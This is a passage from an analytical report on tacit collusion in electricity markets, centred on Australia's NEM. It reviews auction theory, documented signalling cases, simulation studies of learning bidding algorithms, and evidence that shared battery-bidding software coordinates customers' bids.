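Under a uniform price, one owner can offer its 100 MW at $20 while the other asks $120 and sells the remaining 50 MW. The higher offer sets the price for both, so the low bidder makes $10,000 and the high bidder $5,000. The high bidder would rather be the low bidder, but it can't gain by undercutting. If it asked $19, it would sell all 100 MW, but its rival's $20 offer would set the price and the profit would disappear. If the two take turns at the high price, they average $7,500 each, as they do under pay-as-bid, but neither has a reason to undercut.

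In Fabra's model, as Brown and colleagues summarise it, two identical firms each name one price for all their capacity in a repeated auction. They can sustain higher collusive profits under a uniform price than under pay-as-bid, and at some capacity levels taking turns works best. In a 2016 paper, Benjamin disputes the result about taking turns for cases where demand is uncertain. Sellers in the NEM also have ten price bands rather than a single price. Even so, the model is closer to the NEM than the AEMC staff's source, a 1962 paper about auctions of US Treasury bills.

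Dechenaux and Kovenock extended the model in 2007 to let firms offer less than their full capacity. In their version, colluders often offer most of their power at a low price and a small part at the collusive price. This makes collusion hard to spot, because the pattern looks like ordinary bidding. AEMC staff expect even a competitive generator to offer some capacity near the price floor, some near its cost and some near the price cap in case of an extreme price.

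### When collusion looks like self-interest

When the two owners take turns, neither can gain in any single auction by changing its own offer. The high price is therefore a Nash equilibrium and requires no threat of punishment. This makes the two mechanisms harder to tell apart, because each owner is acting in its own immediate interest but they have also coordinated on an outcome that suits them both.

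AEMC staff are particularly concerned about small amounts of withholding, which carry little risk. In the three-plant market with a demand of 185 MW, suppose the $20 plant holds back 10 MW. If the $50 plant doesn't follow, the price stays at $50 and the first owner loses $300 an hour. If the $50 plant also holds back 10 MW, the operator needs 5 MW from the third plant and the price rises to $120. The first owner's profit rises from $3,000 to $9,000 an hour. The owner therefore risks $300 an hour for a possible gain of $6,000 an hour, and can try again every five minutes.

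Brown and colleagues point out that models of electricity auctions often have several Nash equilibria with very different prices. They cite a 1992 argument by Bolle that sellers who settle on the most profitable one are tacitly colluding. A common statistical test compares a firm's actual offers with those that would have maximised its own profit, given what its rivals offered. A firm that has coordinated with others on a high-priced equilibrium can still pass this test. A firm may fail it because it fears retaliation or simply because it is bad at bidding. A 2019 study by Hortaçsu and colleagues linked such failures in Texas to the firms' strategic ability and the sophistication of their managers.

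### What human traders have done

The best-documented case of suspected signalling is from Alberta, Canada. Generators submitted offers for each hour and could change them until two hours before the market cleared. Ten minutes after each hour, the market operator published all the offers with the names removed.

In 2013 Alberta's market monitor alleged that some firms had got around the anonymity of offers. They raised their offer prices for several large units and "tagged" the offers with recognisable patterns, so rivals could tell who had made them and that the high prices would continue. Rivals could then raise their own prices with less fear of being undercut. Their offers bunched together in a narrow band of high prices.

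Two studies tested parts of this account. Brown, Eckert and Lin found in 2018 that firms could have used the patterns to identify the offers of particular large rivals with high probability, and that some firms changed their offers after the patterns appeared. In 2022 Brown and Eckert found that firms could have raised their expected profits by changing their own offers while the patterns were in use. A firm exploiting only its own market power would have little reason to give up that profit. It would have more reason if it expected rivals to react, although the result does not rule out poor bidding. A hearing on the allegations led to the published report being discontinued.

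Fabra and Toro searched Spain's daily electricity prices for 1998 for the pattern predicted by Green and Porter's 1984 model of a cartel. In the model, members cannot observe one another well, so they may be unable to tell whether someone has cheated or demand is weak. They respond to any sufficiently bad result with a temporary price war and then return to high prices. Fabra and Toro found two distinct pricing regimes, and the chance of a price war starting depended on the market shares, revenues and contracts of the two main companies. This fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than Alberta's because it includes no sign of how the companies might have communicated.

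Italian authorities fined three generators in 2012 for colluding in 2010 in the supply of voltage support in Campania, the region around Naples. The firms took turns winning the auctions and kept plants out of the day-ahead market to create demand for the service. They appear to have communicated through public data. Because the operator released bids after a delay, each week's bids were related to those of two weeks before.

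So people have coordinated in electricity auctions using little more than published bids, without learning algorithms. Confirmed cases are rare, though, and Brown and colleagues, two of whom did the Alberta research, describe the empirical work on collusion in this industry as limited.

### How exposed the NEM is

AEMC staff consider the NEM susceptible to collusion because the product is uniform, customers respond little to price, barriers to entry are high, and rivals interact often and visibly. New plants are expensive, need scarce land near transmission lines and can take more than three years to start operating. The ten largest companies produced nearly 80% of the NEM's electricity in 2023. The 2021 move to five-minute settlement increased sellers' interactions from 48 to 288 a day. Full transmission lines also make collusion easier by temporarily shutting out competitors.

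A list like this identifies markets where collusion would be profitable and easy to sustain, which is not evidence that anyone colludes. It also leaves out differences in technology, which work against collusion. Brown and colleagues note that firms with different technologies have difficulty agreeing on a price and on how much each should sell. The NEM mixes coal, gas, hydro, wind, solar and batteries, which have very different costs. The value of a battery's stored energy also changes throughout the day, so a rival that sees a battery sell power at a low price cannot easily tell whether its owner is undercutting an informal arrangement or has a full battery.

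### Contracts and new competitors

Forward contracts weaken the incentive to withhold. Suppose the owner of the $20 plant has already sold 80 MW at a fixed $60 per MWh. At full output, it receives $60 for 80 MW and the market price of $50 for the other 20 MW, which leaves a profit of $3,800 an hour. If it cuts its output to 70 MW, the market price rises to $120, but it has to buy the 10 MW it now lacks at that price, and its profit falls to $2,200. A company that supplies its own retail customers is in a similar position, unless it generates much more than they use.

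This protection is incomplete. The AER notes that a generator might accept losses for a while if high market prices today lead buyers to pay more for next year's contracts. AEMC staff expect the restraint to fade as old contracts expire and companies negotiate new ones at higher prices. Brown and colleagues cite papers by Liski and Montero and by Le Coq, which argue that forward markets can even help sellers collude, because contracts also reduce what a seller gains by cheating.

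New competitors are a more dependable remedy, and in the NEM many of them operate batteries. Energy-Storage.news reports that the market's large-battery capacity grew from 261 MW at the start of 2021 to 6,100 MW at the end of 2025. In its August 2026 report, the AER found that batteries had helped to reduce concentration, including at peak times. The three largest owners of batteries and pumped hydro held 66% of that capacity in June 2024 and 39% at the end of 2025. Across all generation, companies outside the top ten increased their share from 13% in 2021 to 23% in 2025.

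Prices and offers also suggest stronger competition. Evening prices fell in 2025, partly because new batteries offered more power at moderate prices. Batteries also now compete harder to charge. In early 2024, 90% of their charging offers were priced below zero, meaning they would charge only if paid to. Two years later, 68% of the offers were below zero. The AER found no sign of sustained market power across the NEM as a whole.

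The improvement is smallest where sellers have the most power. Concentration fell most in the middle of the day, when solar farms compete, and only slightly in the evening and overnight. Ownership of gas plants, conventional hydro and other sources that can run for long periods is no more diverse than before. Three companies control 96% of this capacity in New South Wales, and a two-hour battery cannot replace it through a long, windless night. The AER also measures concentration by owner, so it treats rival owners that rely on the same bidding software as separate competitors.

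## What learning algorithms do in simulated electricity markets

The condition on δ shows that sellers can sustain a high price once they have reached it, but not how programs that never communicate would reach it. Researchers study this by simulating markets in which learning programs choose the bids, and running them many thousands of times. Prices usually end up above the competitive level, and economists disagree about why. The programs may have learned to retaliate against rivals that undercut them. They may simply have market power. Or they may have stopped experimenting before discovering that a lower price would earn them more.

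### How a program learns to bid

A learning program usually starts with no model of the market. It submits a bid, the market clears, and the program uses the resulting profit to adjust its estimate of what that bid is worth before bidding again. Its rivals are learning at the same time, so an estimate that was accurate a thousand rounds ago may now be wrong because they have changed how they bid.

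Q-learning keeps these estimates in a table, with a row for every situation (or state) and a column for every possible bid. After each round it updates one cell:

Qₜ₊₁(s, a) = (1 − α) Qₜ(s, a) + α [πₜ + δ max Qₜ(s′, a′)]

- s is the state, such as the prices in the previous round, and a is the bid the program chose.
- Qₜ(s, a) is the current estimate of all the discounted profit that will follow from bidding a in state s.
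- πₜ is the profit from the round just played.
- s′ is the new state, and "max Qₜ(s′, a′)" is the highest estimate in its row, which is the value of continuing with the bid that looks best there.
- δ is the discount factor, as before.
- α (alpha) is the learning rate. It lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far one new result moves the old estimate.

Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the program estimates a bid's value at $10,000. It makes the bid, earns $600, and reaches a state where the best bid has an estimated value of $11,000. From this result, the program calculates a new value for the original bid of $600 + 0.95 × $11,000 = $11,050. It then moves its old estimate 15% of the way there, to about $10,158.

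The part in square brackets serves the same purpose as the Bellman equation in battery software. A battery optimiser starts from a price forecast, but a Q-learner has to learn by trial and error. Most studies therefore make the program pick a random bid with probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise the bid with the highest estimate. They usually let ε shrink towards zero, so the program experiments a lot at first and hardly at all by the end. Much of the disagreement about these simulations concerns how the program experiments.

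### Two programs that learned to charge more

The modern debate began with *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which two Q-learning programs sold similar products, not electricity, to the same customers. Each program chose among 15 prices and stored both prices from the previous round, which gives 225 states and a table of 3,375 cells. In the main experiment, a program chose at random about two thirds of the time after 100,000 rounds and about 2% of the time after a million. A run ended when, for both programs, the price with the highest estimated value in each state had not changed for 100,000 rounds.

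Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is what a monopolist would earn. The average over 1,000 runs was 85%. When they varied the learning rate and how quickly experimentation faded, the average stayed between 70% and 90%.

They then tested whether the programs retaliated against price cuts. Once prices had settled, they forced one program to cut its price for a single round, then let both continue as before. In one example, both programs were charging 1.78 before the forced cut, and the rival lowered its price to about 1.54 in the next round. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and it typically cost the program that made it 3% to 4% of its discounted profit.

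Two further checks supported the same conclusion. Retaliation is little deterrent to a program that gives little weight to future profit, and the profit measure fell to 16% when δ was 0.35. Programs without memory cannot retaliate, and they earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned genuine tacit collusion.

### Four generators on a small grid

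Electricity markets also have transmission limits, fixed demand and a uniform price at each location. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) is the most direct test of collusion in that setting. Its market has seven nodes (points on the grid, each with its own price) and four generators with a combined capacity of 157 MW. Each generator's program maximises that generator's profit and has no instruction to collude.

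A generator offers its power in 12 steps whose prices rise in a straight line from its true cost. The program chooses only the slope, and a slope of zero means bidding at cost. After each round the program observes its own output and profit and the price at every node, but not its rivals' bids. Hidden bids need not prevent collusion. Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* that Q-learners in a market like Green and Porter's can learn to collude if they have enough time. Their collusion includes temporary price wars, which follow weak demand as well as cheating.

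Seredyński and Tsaousoglou use a method called TD3 because a slope can take any value, so a table of estimates would not work. In TD3, one neural network (the actor) chooses the bid and others (the critics) learn to predict how much profit it will bring. Training lasts 100,000 rounds, about as many as the NEM runs in 347 days. The programs bid at random for the first 4,000 rounds, then gradually stop experimenting over the following months of simulated trading. All measurements come from the last 10,000 rounds.

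The study covers 18 versions of this market, one for each combination of three levels of demand, three degrees of difference between the generators' costs, and a grid with or without line limits. Total demand ranges from 66 to 96 MW. Without line limits, any three generators could meet even the highest demand, so no single generator is pivotal.

Without line limits, prices were only modestly above the competitive level and followed no clear pattern. With limits they were much higher, and they rose further when demand was high or the generators' costs were similar. This suggests that market power explains much of the increase. Prices rose least in the versions where no generator is pivotal, which is where collusion would be easiest to recognise.

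### Three tests for collusion

A seller exercising market power alone already makes its most profitable bid, while a colluding seller could usually earn more now by undercutting but doesn't because it would earn less later. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou built three tests around this difference and applied them to three of the 18 versions. They chose versions where bidding had settled, the programs were not all bidding at the maximum slope, and some generator could gain from changing its bid for one round. All three have line limits. Two have low demand and medium or large cost differences, and the third has medium demand and large cost differences.

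**Punishing a deviation.** The researchers forced one generator to submit its most profitable bid for the current round, given its rivals' latest bids. In both low-demand versions, rivals responded with lower bids, which reduced the deviating generator's profit, and then gradually returned to their earlier bids. With medium cost differences, one of the three rivals hardly reacted, perhaps because the other two could punish the deviation without it. In the medium-demand version, no rival retaliated and the deviating generator kept its gain.

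The researchers retrained the programs with a very low discount factor and almost no record of past rounds, which removed most of their foresight and memory. If retaliation had been holding prices up, bids should have fallen towards cost, but they stayed at similar levels overall, with some rising and some falling. In the low-demand versions, however, the programs no longer responded to a forced deviation.

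Seredyński and Tsaousoglou count this second result as evidence of collusion, but it is weak evidence. A program with almost no memory can hardly respond to what a rival did earlier, so the response was almost certain to disappear. The more informative finding is that bids stayed high without it. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou acknowledge that market power from the full lines supports part of the high price in these versions too.

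**Repeated best responses.** Starting from the learned bids, the researchers repeatedly let each generator in turn switch to its most profitable bid for one round. In the low-demand versions, the first generators to switch gained, but as the others followed, profits generally fell below their starting level. The medium-demand version did not show this pattern. The test shows that undercutting would pay at first and that all-out competition would leave the sellers worse off, but not that this is why the programs didn't undercut. Programs that had never found the better bid would produce the same result.

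On these criteria, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou classify the two low-demand versions as consistent with tacit collusion and the medium-demand version as market power. They call the findings an alarm bell but not conclusive.

The three versions were chosen because they looked suspicious, so the two-out-of-three result can't be used to estimate how often collusion would arise. Demand, costs and the network also stay fixed throughout each run, so a program never has to work out whether a price fell because a rival undercut it or because the wind picked up. During training, the critics can use joint information about the whole market, which could make coordination easier to learn. The programs bid separately afterwards, but rival companies would not normally train their software with such shared information.

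### Batteries that withhold without colluding

Learning programs can raise costs through market power alone. *Market Power and Platform Design in Decentralized Electricity Trading* (Eschenbaum and Greber, 2026) gives an idea of how much by simulating a local market in which six participants trade solar power through a platform and buy the rest of their electricity from the grid. Three of them control batteries. The platform uses a formula to set prices between the US$0.05 per kilowatt-hour that the grid pays for exports and the US$0.30 it charges for imports.

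Each battery's program is a neural network, and the training method calculates exactly how that program's trades move the price. The researchers can block that calculation, so that an otherwise identical program learns as if its trades had no effect on the price. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of market power.

The community paid the grid US$5.71 a day when the programs ignored their influence on the price and US$6.07 when they used it, an increase of 6.3%. A separate training run of the same setup gave an increase of 9.3%, so the exact figure is not reliable. The programs raised the price by discharging less in the evening, when buyers paid about 23% more.

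To check that the programs had finished learning, Eschenbaum and Greber retrained each one to do as well as it could while holding the others fixed. None could save its owner more than a cent a day, so the outcome is close to a Nash equilibrium. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) proposes a similar check for simulated wholesale markets and tries it on a 39-node grid. Such a check can rule out unfinished learning but not, by itself, collusion, because a collusive arrangement can also be a Nash equilibrium.

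The design of the local market itself makes collusion unlikely. Each game ends after 24 hours, and in the main version the programs cannot see what the others did, so they cannot retaliate. Eschenbaum and Greber leave open whether programs that give more weight to future profits would collude in a market with no end date.

Another experiment, in a smaller community, divided a fixed 10 kilowatt-hours of storage among different numbers of owners. Strategic bidding raised grid costs by 37% with one owner, 17% with two, and 0.9% with three, the last too small to distinguish from zero. The single owner withheld 71% of the energy it would otherwise have exported. It gained only US$0.08 a day from this, while the other two participants together paid about US$0.82 more, because the community had to buy more from the grid. The Columbia model of battery withholding also showed that a few competitors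 greatly reduce the effect.

The market's rules also mattered. A pricing formula based on a fixed midpoint between the two grid prices made withholding pointless and nearly eliminated it. Letting the programs see past prices increased the cost of strategic bidding from 9.3% to 19.7%, but results varied so much between runs that Eschenbaum and Greber advise caution about the size of the increase.

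### Learned punishment or failed exploration

The interpretation of these results has shifted considerably, as two versions of one battery study show. An early conference version, Abada and Lambin's *Algorithms in Power Markets*, simulated a few companies that each used Q-learning to run a fleet of household batteries. The programs used only past market prices and had no information that competitors existed. The paper reported that they "systematically reproduce collusive outcomes". The later, revised version, *Artificial Intelligence* (Abada and Lambin, 2020), calls the outcomes "seemingly collusive" and argues that they could come from imperfect exploration instead of sophisticated strategy.

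A simplified market shows how that can happen. The two owners from the tacit-collusion example each have a 100 MW plant that costs $20 per MWh to run, and demand is 100 MW. Their bidding programs can ask only $120 or $100 per MWh. If both ask $120, each earns $5,000 an hour. If both ask $100, each earns $4,000. If only one asks $100, it sells everything and earns $8,000 while the other earns nothing. Whatever the other program asks, a program therefore earns more that hour by asking $100.

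Now suppose both programs have mostly made the same offer at the same time, so each estimates a profit of $5,000 from offering $120 and $4,000 from offering $100. Both therefore offer $120. These programs have no memory and look only at the current round's profit, so neither can punish the other. If one tries $100 alone, it earns $8,000, and with a learning rate of 0.15 its estimate for $100 rises to 0.85 × $4,000 + 0.15 × $8,000 = $4,600. That is still below $5,000, so it returns to $120. A second experiment would raise the estimate to $5,110 and the high price would collapse, but that experiment never happens if experimentation has almost stopped by then.

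*Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) derives a general version of this result for two simple Q-learners without memory. The programs never learn to compete if experimentation fades too quickly, and they do not settle on cooperation if it continues at a constant rate forever. In the paper's market simulations, programs that kept experimenting more also cooperated less.

Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, applies similar reasoning to Calvano and colleagues' own market. A program forms its first estimates while its rival is also bidding at random, and those estimates can persist after both stop bidding randomly. Lambin reports that programs without memory also reach high prices in this market, which contradicts the original finding that they price almost competitively. He argues that the programs' simultaneous experimentation produces both the high prices and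 the apparent punishment, and that neither causes the other. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion by proving that Q-learners with memory of the previous prices can still lock in a high price because they never learn the value of undercutting.

Calvano's group had already answered an earlier critique by Asker and colleagues in a 2023 paper, *Algorithmic Collusion*. It distinguishes genuine collusion, where retaliation sustains the high price, from spurious collusion, where the programs failed to find a profitable price cut. The paper attributes the difference to how programs explore and maintains that those that experiment at random do learn genuine collusion.

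The most thorough challenge to that position came in October 2026, in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in Calvano's market, then switched learning off and examined the finished strategies. They reproduced the original pattern almost perfectly. When they forced one learner to cut its price, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and in 98% of pairs both prices later returned to their earlier levels.

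They then forced a program to raise its price. A cartel would have no reason to punish a price increase, yet the rival cut its price in 960 pairs, much as it had after a price cut. In 914 pairs, every combination of prices eventually led back to the same resting point or cycle, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had seen the same thing in 92% of their runs and took it as a sign of robust cooperation.

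Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that the one-round price cut in the original test loses money in 92% of pairs. But a program doesn't have to return to its old strategy after one round. Their most damaging result is that the best possible sequence of prices against each frozen rival would raise profit by 17.5% on average. At least one program could have gained this way in all but one of the 1,024 pairs, so the supposed punishment would not have deterred a competent competitor.

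That figure is hard to reconcile with the original study, in which about half the runs ended in a Nash equilibrium and the average loss from not responding optimally was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their algorithms differently, using a fixed two million rounds with regular restarts, and they trained only five pairs under the original rules, as a check. The size of the possible gain may therefore depend on the training procedure. This is less of a problem for the tests with price increases, because Epivent and Lambin had already found the same response in Calvano's market.

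On balance, it is well established that the algorithms reach high prices, but not that retaliation sustains them. The same doubt applies to the electricity study, because Seredyński and Tsaousoglou did not test whether rivals would also "punish" a generator that was forced to bid higher, or calculate the most profitable deviation over many rounds. Their simulated bids also stayed high when they removed the algorithms' memory, as Lambin's prices did.

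But failed exploration is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) studies programs that never stop experimenting. They keep moving between high and low prices, but they can spend long periods at the cooperative strategies if those withstand small disturbances better than the others. Their average price can therefore be high even though they never settle into a permanent arrangement.

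### How much depends on the set-up

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, and high profits appeared in all of them. But in every combination the programs experimented at random and gradually stopped, so the test doesn't show whether the result holds for other ways of exploring. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists conditions that earlier work found can lead to spurious collusion, including little exploration, updates only for the action a program chose, and rivals that often choose the same action. A review, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), cites work in which Q-learners that explore enough show no collusion.

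Abada and colleagues found that several better alternatives to Q-learning, including an actor-critic algorithm, cooperated less and earned more than the Q-learners they competed against. An owner choosing software independently would therefore have reason to drop Q-learning. Abada and colleagues suggest that if everyone in a market keeps using an overly simple algorithm, that might itself be a sign of collusion.

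Other studies don't fit that pattern. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's programs also use actors and critics, and two versions of their market still look collusive. *By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024) tested two widely used deep-learning methods with three and five online sellers. Both methods produced high prices, even when sellers could see only their own prices. Average prices went above the monopoly price that the study uses as a benchmark. A well-run cartel would have no reason to charge that much, so this result is hard to read as skilful coordination.

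None of these algorithms is known to bid in the NEM, and the 2025 review finds little evidence that Q-learning is common in commercial pricing generally.

In Calvano's market, the profit measure fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. The decline was much slower than in Eschenbaum and Greber's local market, where market power had practically no effect once there were three storage owners. If learning programs reach collusive prices, adding competitors may help less than it does against ordinary withholding. The two markets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

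In *PowerMarketJax*, Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026) simulated several kinds of electricity market, including wholesale markets with 66 British generators, in which each program learned independently. They found that the programs can miss a better strategy when the gain requires many of them to change their bids together. In other cases, a strategy stops being profitable once enough programs adopt it.

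Differences between sellers had less effect than theory suggests. When Calvano and colleagues cut one firm's cost to a quarter of the other's, the profit measure fell only from 85% to 71%. Random changes in demand reduced it to between 70% and 80%. It fell most, to below 60%, when a competitor entered and left at random, which also often made price cuts profitable. The study tested these complications one at a time, but the NEM has all of them at once.

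With mid-range settings, Calvano's programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or about eight years of five-minute auctions. Profits began to rise well before that, but in a real market the programs would have spent much of that time risking their owners' money on random offers. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's 100,000 rounds, about a year of auctions, are more plausible, but demand and costs were fixed in their simulation, whereas they change in the NEM.

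A company would more sensibly train its software in a simulation first, but what programs learn about one another does not transfer well. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs that had not trained together, the profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%. It recovered substantially in less than a tenth of the original training time, but that was still tens of thousands of rounds, or several months in the NEM. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment with learning switched off. On a scale from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price, programs that had not trained together averaged 0.13, compared with 0.67 for those that had.

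This would protect a market in which each company trains its bidder separately and then leaves it unchanged. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite at least one exception, work by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which programs that remembered only their own last price kept colluding when they met new partners. Calvano and colleagues also suggest that programs of the same type may coordinate more easily. Their experiments, like most later studies, mostly matched identical algorithms.

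## When competitors use the same bidding software

Separate training helped keep prices down in the simulations, but many rival battery owners in the NEM use the same bidding software, usually Tesla's or Fluence's.

When competing battery owners use the same software provider, their bids may move together because they are based on the same forecast. The software may also hold one customer's battery back to protect the profits of the others. Similar bids alone do not show that this is happening, because a shared forecast is enough to produce them even if each battery is bid only for its own owner's profit.

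### One forecast for many batteries

Suppose ten batteries of equal size each offer power at the evening price they forecast, and each forecast is typically wrong by $40 per MWh. If the forecasts come from ten providers whose errors are independent, the errors mostly cancel, and the average offer is typically wrong by $40/√10, or about $13. If one provider supplies all ten forecasts, the errors are identical and the average offer is typically wrong by $40. Over many evenings the average offer is the same in both cases, but it varies about three times as much with a single provider.

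Concentration also makes offers respond more strongly to real news. A battery's owner can ask for more when it expects rivals to ask for more. If its provider serves only a tenth of the market, a warning of scarcity says little about what the other 90% have heard. If the provider serves everyone, all the rivals have had the same warning and will raise their offers too. Eschenbaum's theoretical model puts this as

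S = ξΛ / (1 − dρΛ), where Λ = Σ xₖ / (2β − d(1 − ρ)xₖ)

- S is how much the average offer rises when every provider's estimate of scarcity rises by one unit.
- xₖ is provider k's share of the batteries, and Σ means adding up over all providers.
- ρ (rho) is the correlation between different providers' estimates.
- β is how quickly a battery loses sales as it raises its offer.
- d is how much it gains when the others raise theirs.
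- ξ (xi) is how directly scarcity increases what it can sell.

With β = 1, ξ = 1, d = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, S is 0.64 for ten equal providers, 0.68 for three and 0.83 for one. The variance of the average offer is about three times as large with one provider as with ten, partly because errors cancel less when there are fewer providers.

The average price stays the same in this model, but customers can still pay more because they use more electricity when it is scarce. Suppose they use 100 MWh in one hour and 200 MWh in another. At prices of $90 and $110 per MWh, they pay $31,000. At $60 and $140, the average price is still $100, but they pay $34,000. No battery in this example acts to benefit another. A battery that responds strongly to scarcity also saves more energy for the hours when it is needed most, but the model's measure of consumer loss leaves out this benefit.

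### How closely the bids move

Eschenbaum's data run from April 2025 to February 2026. On 1 July 2025, under a disclosure reform, AEMO began publishing how much energy batteries had held on the previous trading day, along with regional totals. This gave all bidders better information about scarcity. Before that, they had to work out their rivals' reserves from prices, bids and output.

For every pair of batteries, Eschenbaum calculated how closely their bids moved together within each day, looking at both the price level at which each battery offered its energy and when it rebid. A correlation of 1 means the bids moved perfectly in step, and 0 means they had no relationship.

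| Pair of batteries | Price level, before reform | Price level, after | Rebid timing, before | Rebid timing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same provider, same region | 0.369 | 0.371 | 0.216 | 0.354 |
| Same provider, different region | 0.221 | 0.178 | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| Different provider, same region | 0.271 | 0.226 | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Different provider, different region | 0.217 | 0.180 | 0.050 | 0.035 |

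The timing of rebids is the clearest sign of shared software. Batteries with different providers rebid at almost unrelated times even when they face the same local price, while batteries with the same provider show some synchronisation even when they are in different states. Synchronisation between same-provider batteries increased after the reform, especially within a region.

Eschenbaum reports that price levels moved together more strongly after the reform, but the increase is only relative. The correlation hardly changed for batteries with the same provider and region, and it fell for every other kind of pair. To remove whatever a provider does everywhere at once, he compares pairs in the same region with pairs in different regions. The gap between their correlations widened by 0.045, and by 0.147 for prices in the top bands, where operators put energy they would rather keep. It also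 widened for charging bids and for both "raise" and "lower" frequency services.

Top-band prices also became more sensitive to how much energy a region's batteries held. In the early evening peak, the difference between their responses to scarcity and to plenty grew by $1,136 per MWh for each standard deviation in the storage measure. Prices in the lower bands, which secure a battery's basic sales, did not become more sensitive. Because this estimate doesn't compare providers, it shows that battery bids reflected the new information, but not that shared software caused the change.

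The reform apparently helped owners too. Eschenbaum altered a random selection of energy bids and calculated what each owner would have earned. In 13.0% of the sampled cases before the reform, at least one change would have earned the owner over $100 more, compared with 0.9% afterwards. But the data cover just three months before the reform and eight after, so the seasons and the arrival of new batteries could account for some of the drop.

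Regions with more concentrated providers also had more closely matched top-band energy offers and larger swings in the average offer during the day. The comparison covers only four regions, so almost any other difference between them could produce this pattern, and Eschenbaum treats the pattern as descriptive.

### Whose profits the bids protect

To distinguish a shared forecast from shared interests, Eschenbaum looks for profit that owners passed up. Suppose a battery has some megawatts offered just above the market price. Moving them to a lower price band would earn its owner another $60, after subtracting the value of the energy used, but would also lower the regional price by $2 per MWh. Rival-owned batteries on the same software are selling 50 MWh in that interval, so they would lose $100.

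Software that cared only about the owner would make the change. If it doesn't, the restraint makes sense only if

G + λK ≤ 0.

G is the change in the owner's profit, here $60, and K is the change in the profits of other firms' batteries with the same provider, here −$100. The conduct parameter λ (lambda) is the weight the bidder appears to put on those firms' profits. If λ = 0, the bidder considers only the owner's profit, and if λ = 1, it weights the other firms' profits equally with the owner's. Since 60 − 100λ ≤ 0, λ must be at least 0.6.

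The test builds up these figures from the public record:

1. It estimates how much energy each battery held. For the months before the reform, Eschenbaum reconstructed this from metered charging and discharging. When he tried the same method on later months, its results had a median correlation of 0.956 with the published figures.
2. It estimates what the stored energy was worth, using the Bellman equation and the previous 90 days of market data.
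3. It takes intervals between 4 pm and 10 pm in which a battery had capacity priced just above the market price, and moves 10%, 25% or 50% of the relevant offer down to the price at which the market cleared.
4. It clears the market again with an open-source copy of AEMO's dispatch program, leaving all other bids alone. With unaltered bids, this copy typically came within five cents of the true price.
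5. It calculates G and K for each altered bid, then tries values of λ from 0 to 1. Whatever gain a given λ fails to explain, it squares and adds to a total. The estimate is the λ with the smallest total.

In the example, the unexplained gain is $60 at λ = 0, which adds 3,600 to the total. At λ = 0.3, the gain is $30 and adds 900. From λ = 0.6 upwards, it adds nothing.

The test requires at least two firms with batteries on the same software in the same region, so it covers only 12 batteries on Tesla's Autobidder and 7 on Fluence's Mosaic. The data for these batteries contain 15,882 battery-intervals and 49,481 altered bids. All but 2,804 of the altered bids were for energy.

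### What the test found

The results depend on the provider's share of near-margin battery capacity, meaning the battery megawatts priced within one band of the market price. Each percentage below is the reduction in total unexplained gain, measured in squared dollars, when the test uses the estimated λ instead of zero.

| Provider's near-margin share | Tesla: λ | Tesla: gain explained | Fluence: λ | Fluence: gain explained |
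|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| 30–40% | 1.00 | 25.2% | 0.74 | 6.5% |
| 40–50% | 1.00 | 27.8% | 1.00 | 18.0% |
| 50–60% | 1.00 | 13.8% | 1.00 | 12.0% |
| 60–70% | 1.00 | 20.1% | 1.00 | 10.6% |

When a provider's share near the margin is between 30% and 70%, counting its other customers' losses makes the bids easier to explain, usually with those losses at full weight (λ = 1). Below 30%, counting them makes almost no difference, and above 70%, too few intervals involve more than one owner to test this. Eschenbaum concludes that the software acts as if it maximises its customers' joint profits once the provider is large enough. Shares of 30–70% near the margin correspond to roughly 20–60% of a region's installed battery capacity. Tesla was in that range in 98% of evening intervals in Queensland, and Fluence in 80% of those in Victoria.

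The λ of 1 is weaker evidence than it looks. Every altered bid adds supply, so it usually lowers the price and costs the other customers money. Raising λ can therefore only help explain why the software held back. If one owner in the example had passed up $150 instead of $60, even λ = 1 would leave $50 unexplained, and the total would keep falling until λ reached 1. As a check, Eschenbaum randomly shuffled the rivals' losses among the altered bids. The shuffled data often gave a λ of 1 for Tesla too, but usually gave much lower values for Fluence. The sample also contains no bids altered to raise the price, which could have shown that a weight of 1 was too high.

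The share of the gain explained is more informative. Shuffled data rarely explained more than about 5% for Tesla or 3.5% for Fluence in the 30–70% range, well below the real figures. Even so, joint profit leaves 72% to 94% of the missed profit unexplained. The rest may come from forecasting errors, private contracts or mistakes in the estimated value of energy.

The most useful check uses placebo groups. For each battery, Eschenbaum replaced its fellow customers with batteries that had other owners and other providers, but were also near the margin in the same region and interval. He matched the groups on number and capacity, so they would lose about as much from a fall in price. None of the 500 placebo groups explained the bids as well as the real customers did. For Fluence, the real group explained 9.7% of the gain, and the placebo groups averaged 2.1%. For Tesla, the figures were 19.6%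 and 13.2%, so about two thirds of Tesla's apparent effect also appears among batteries that don't use its software.

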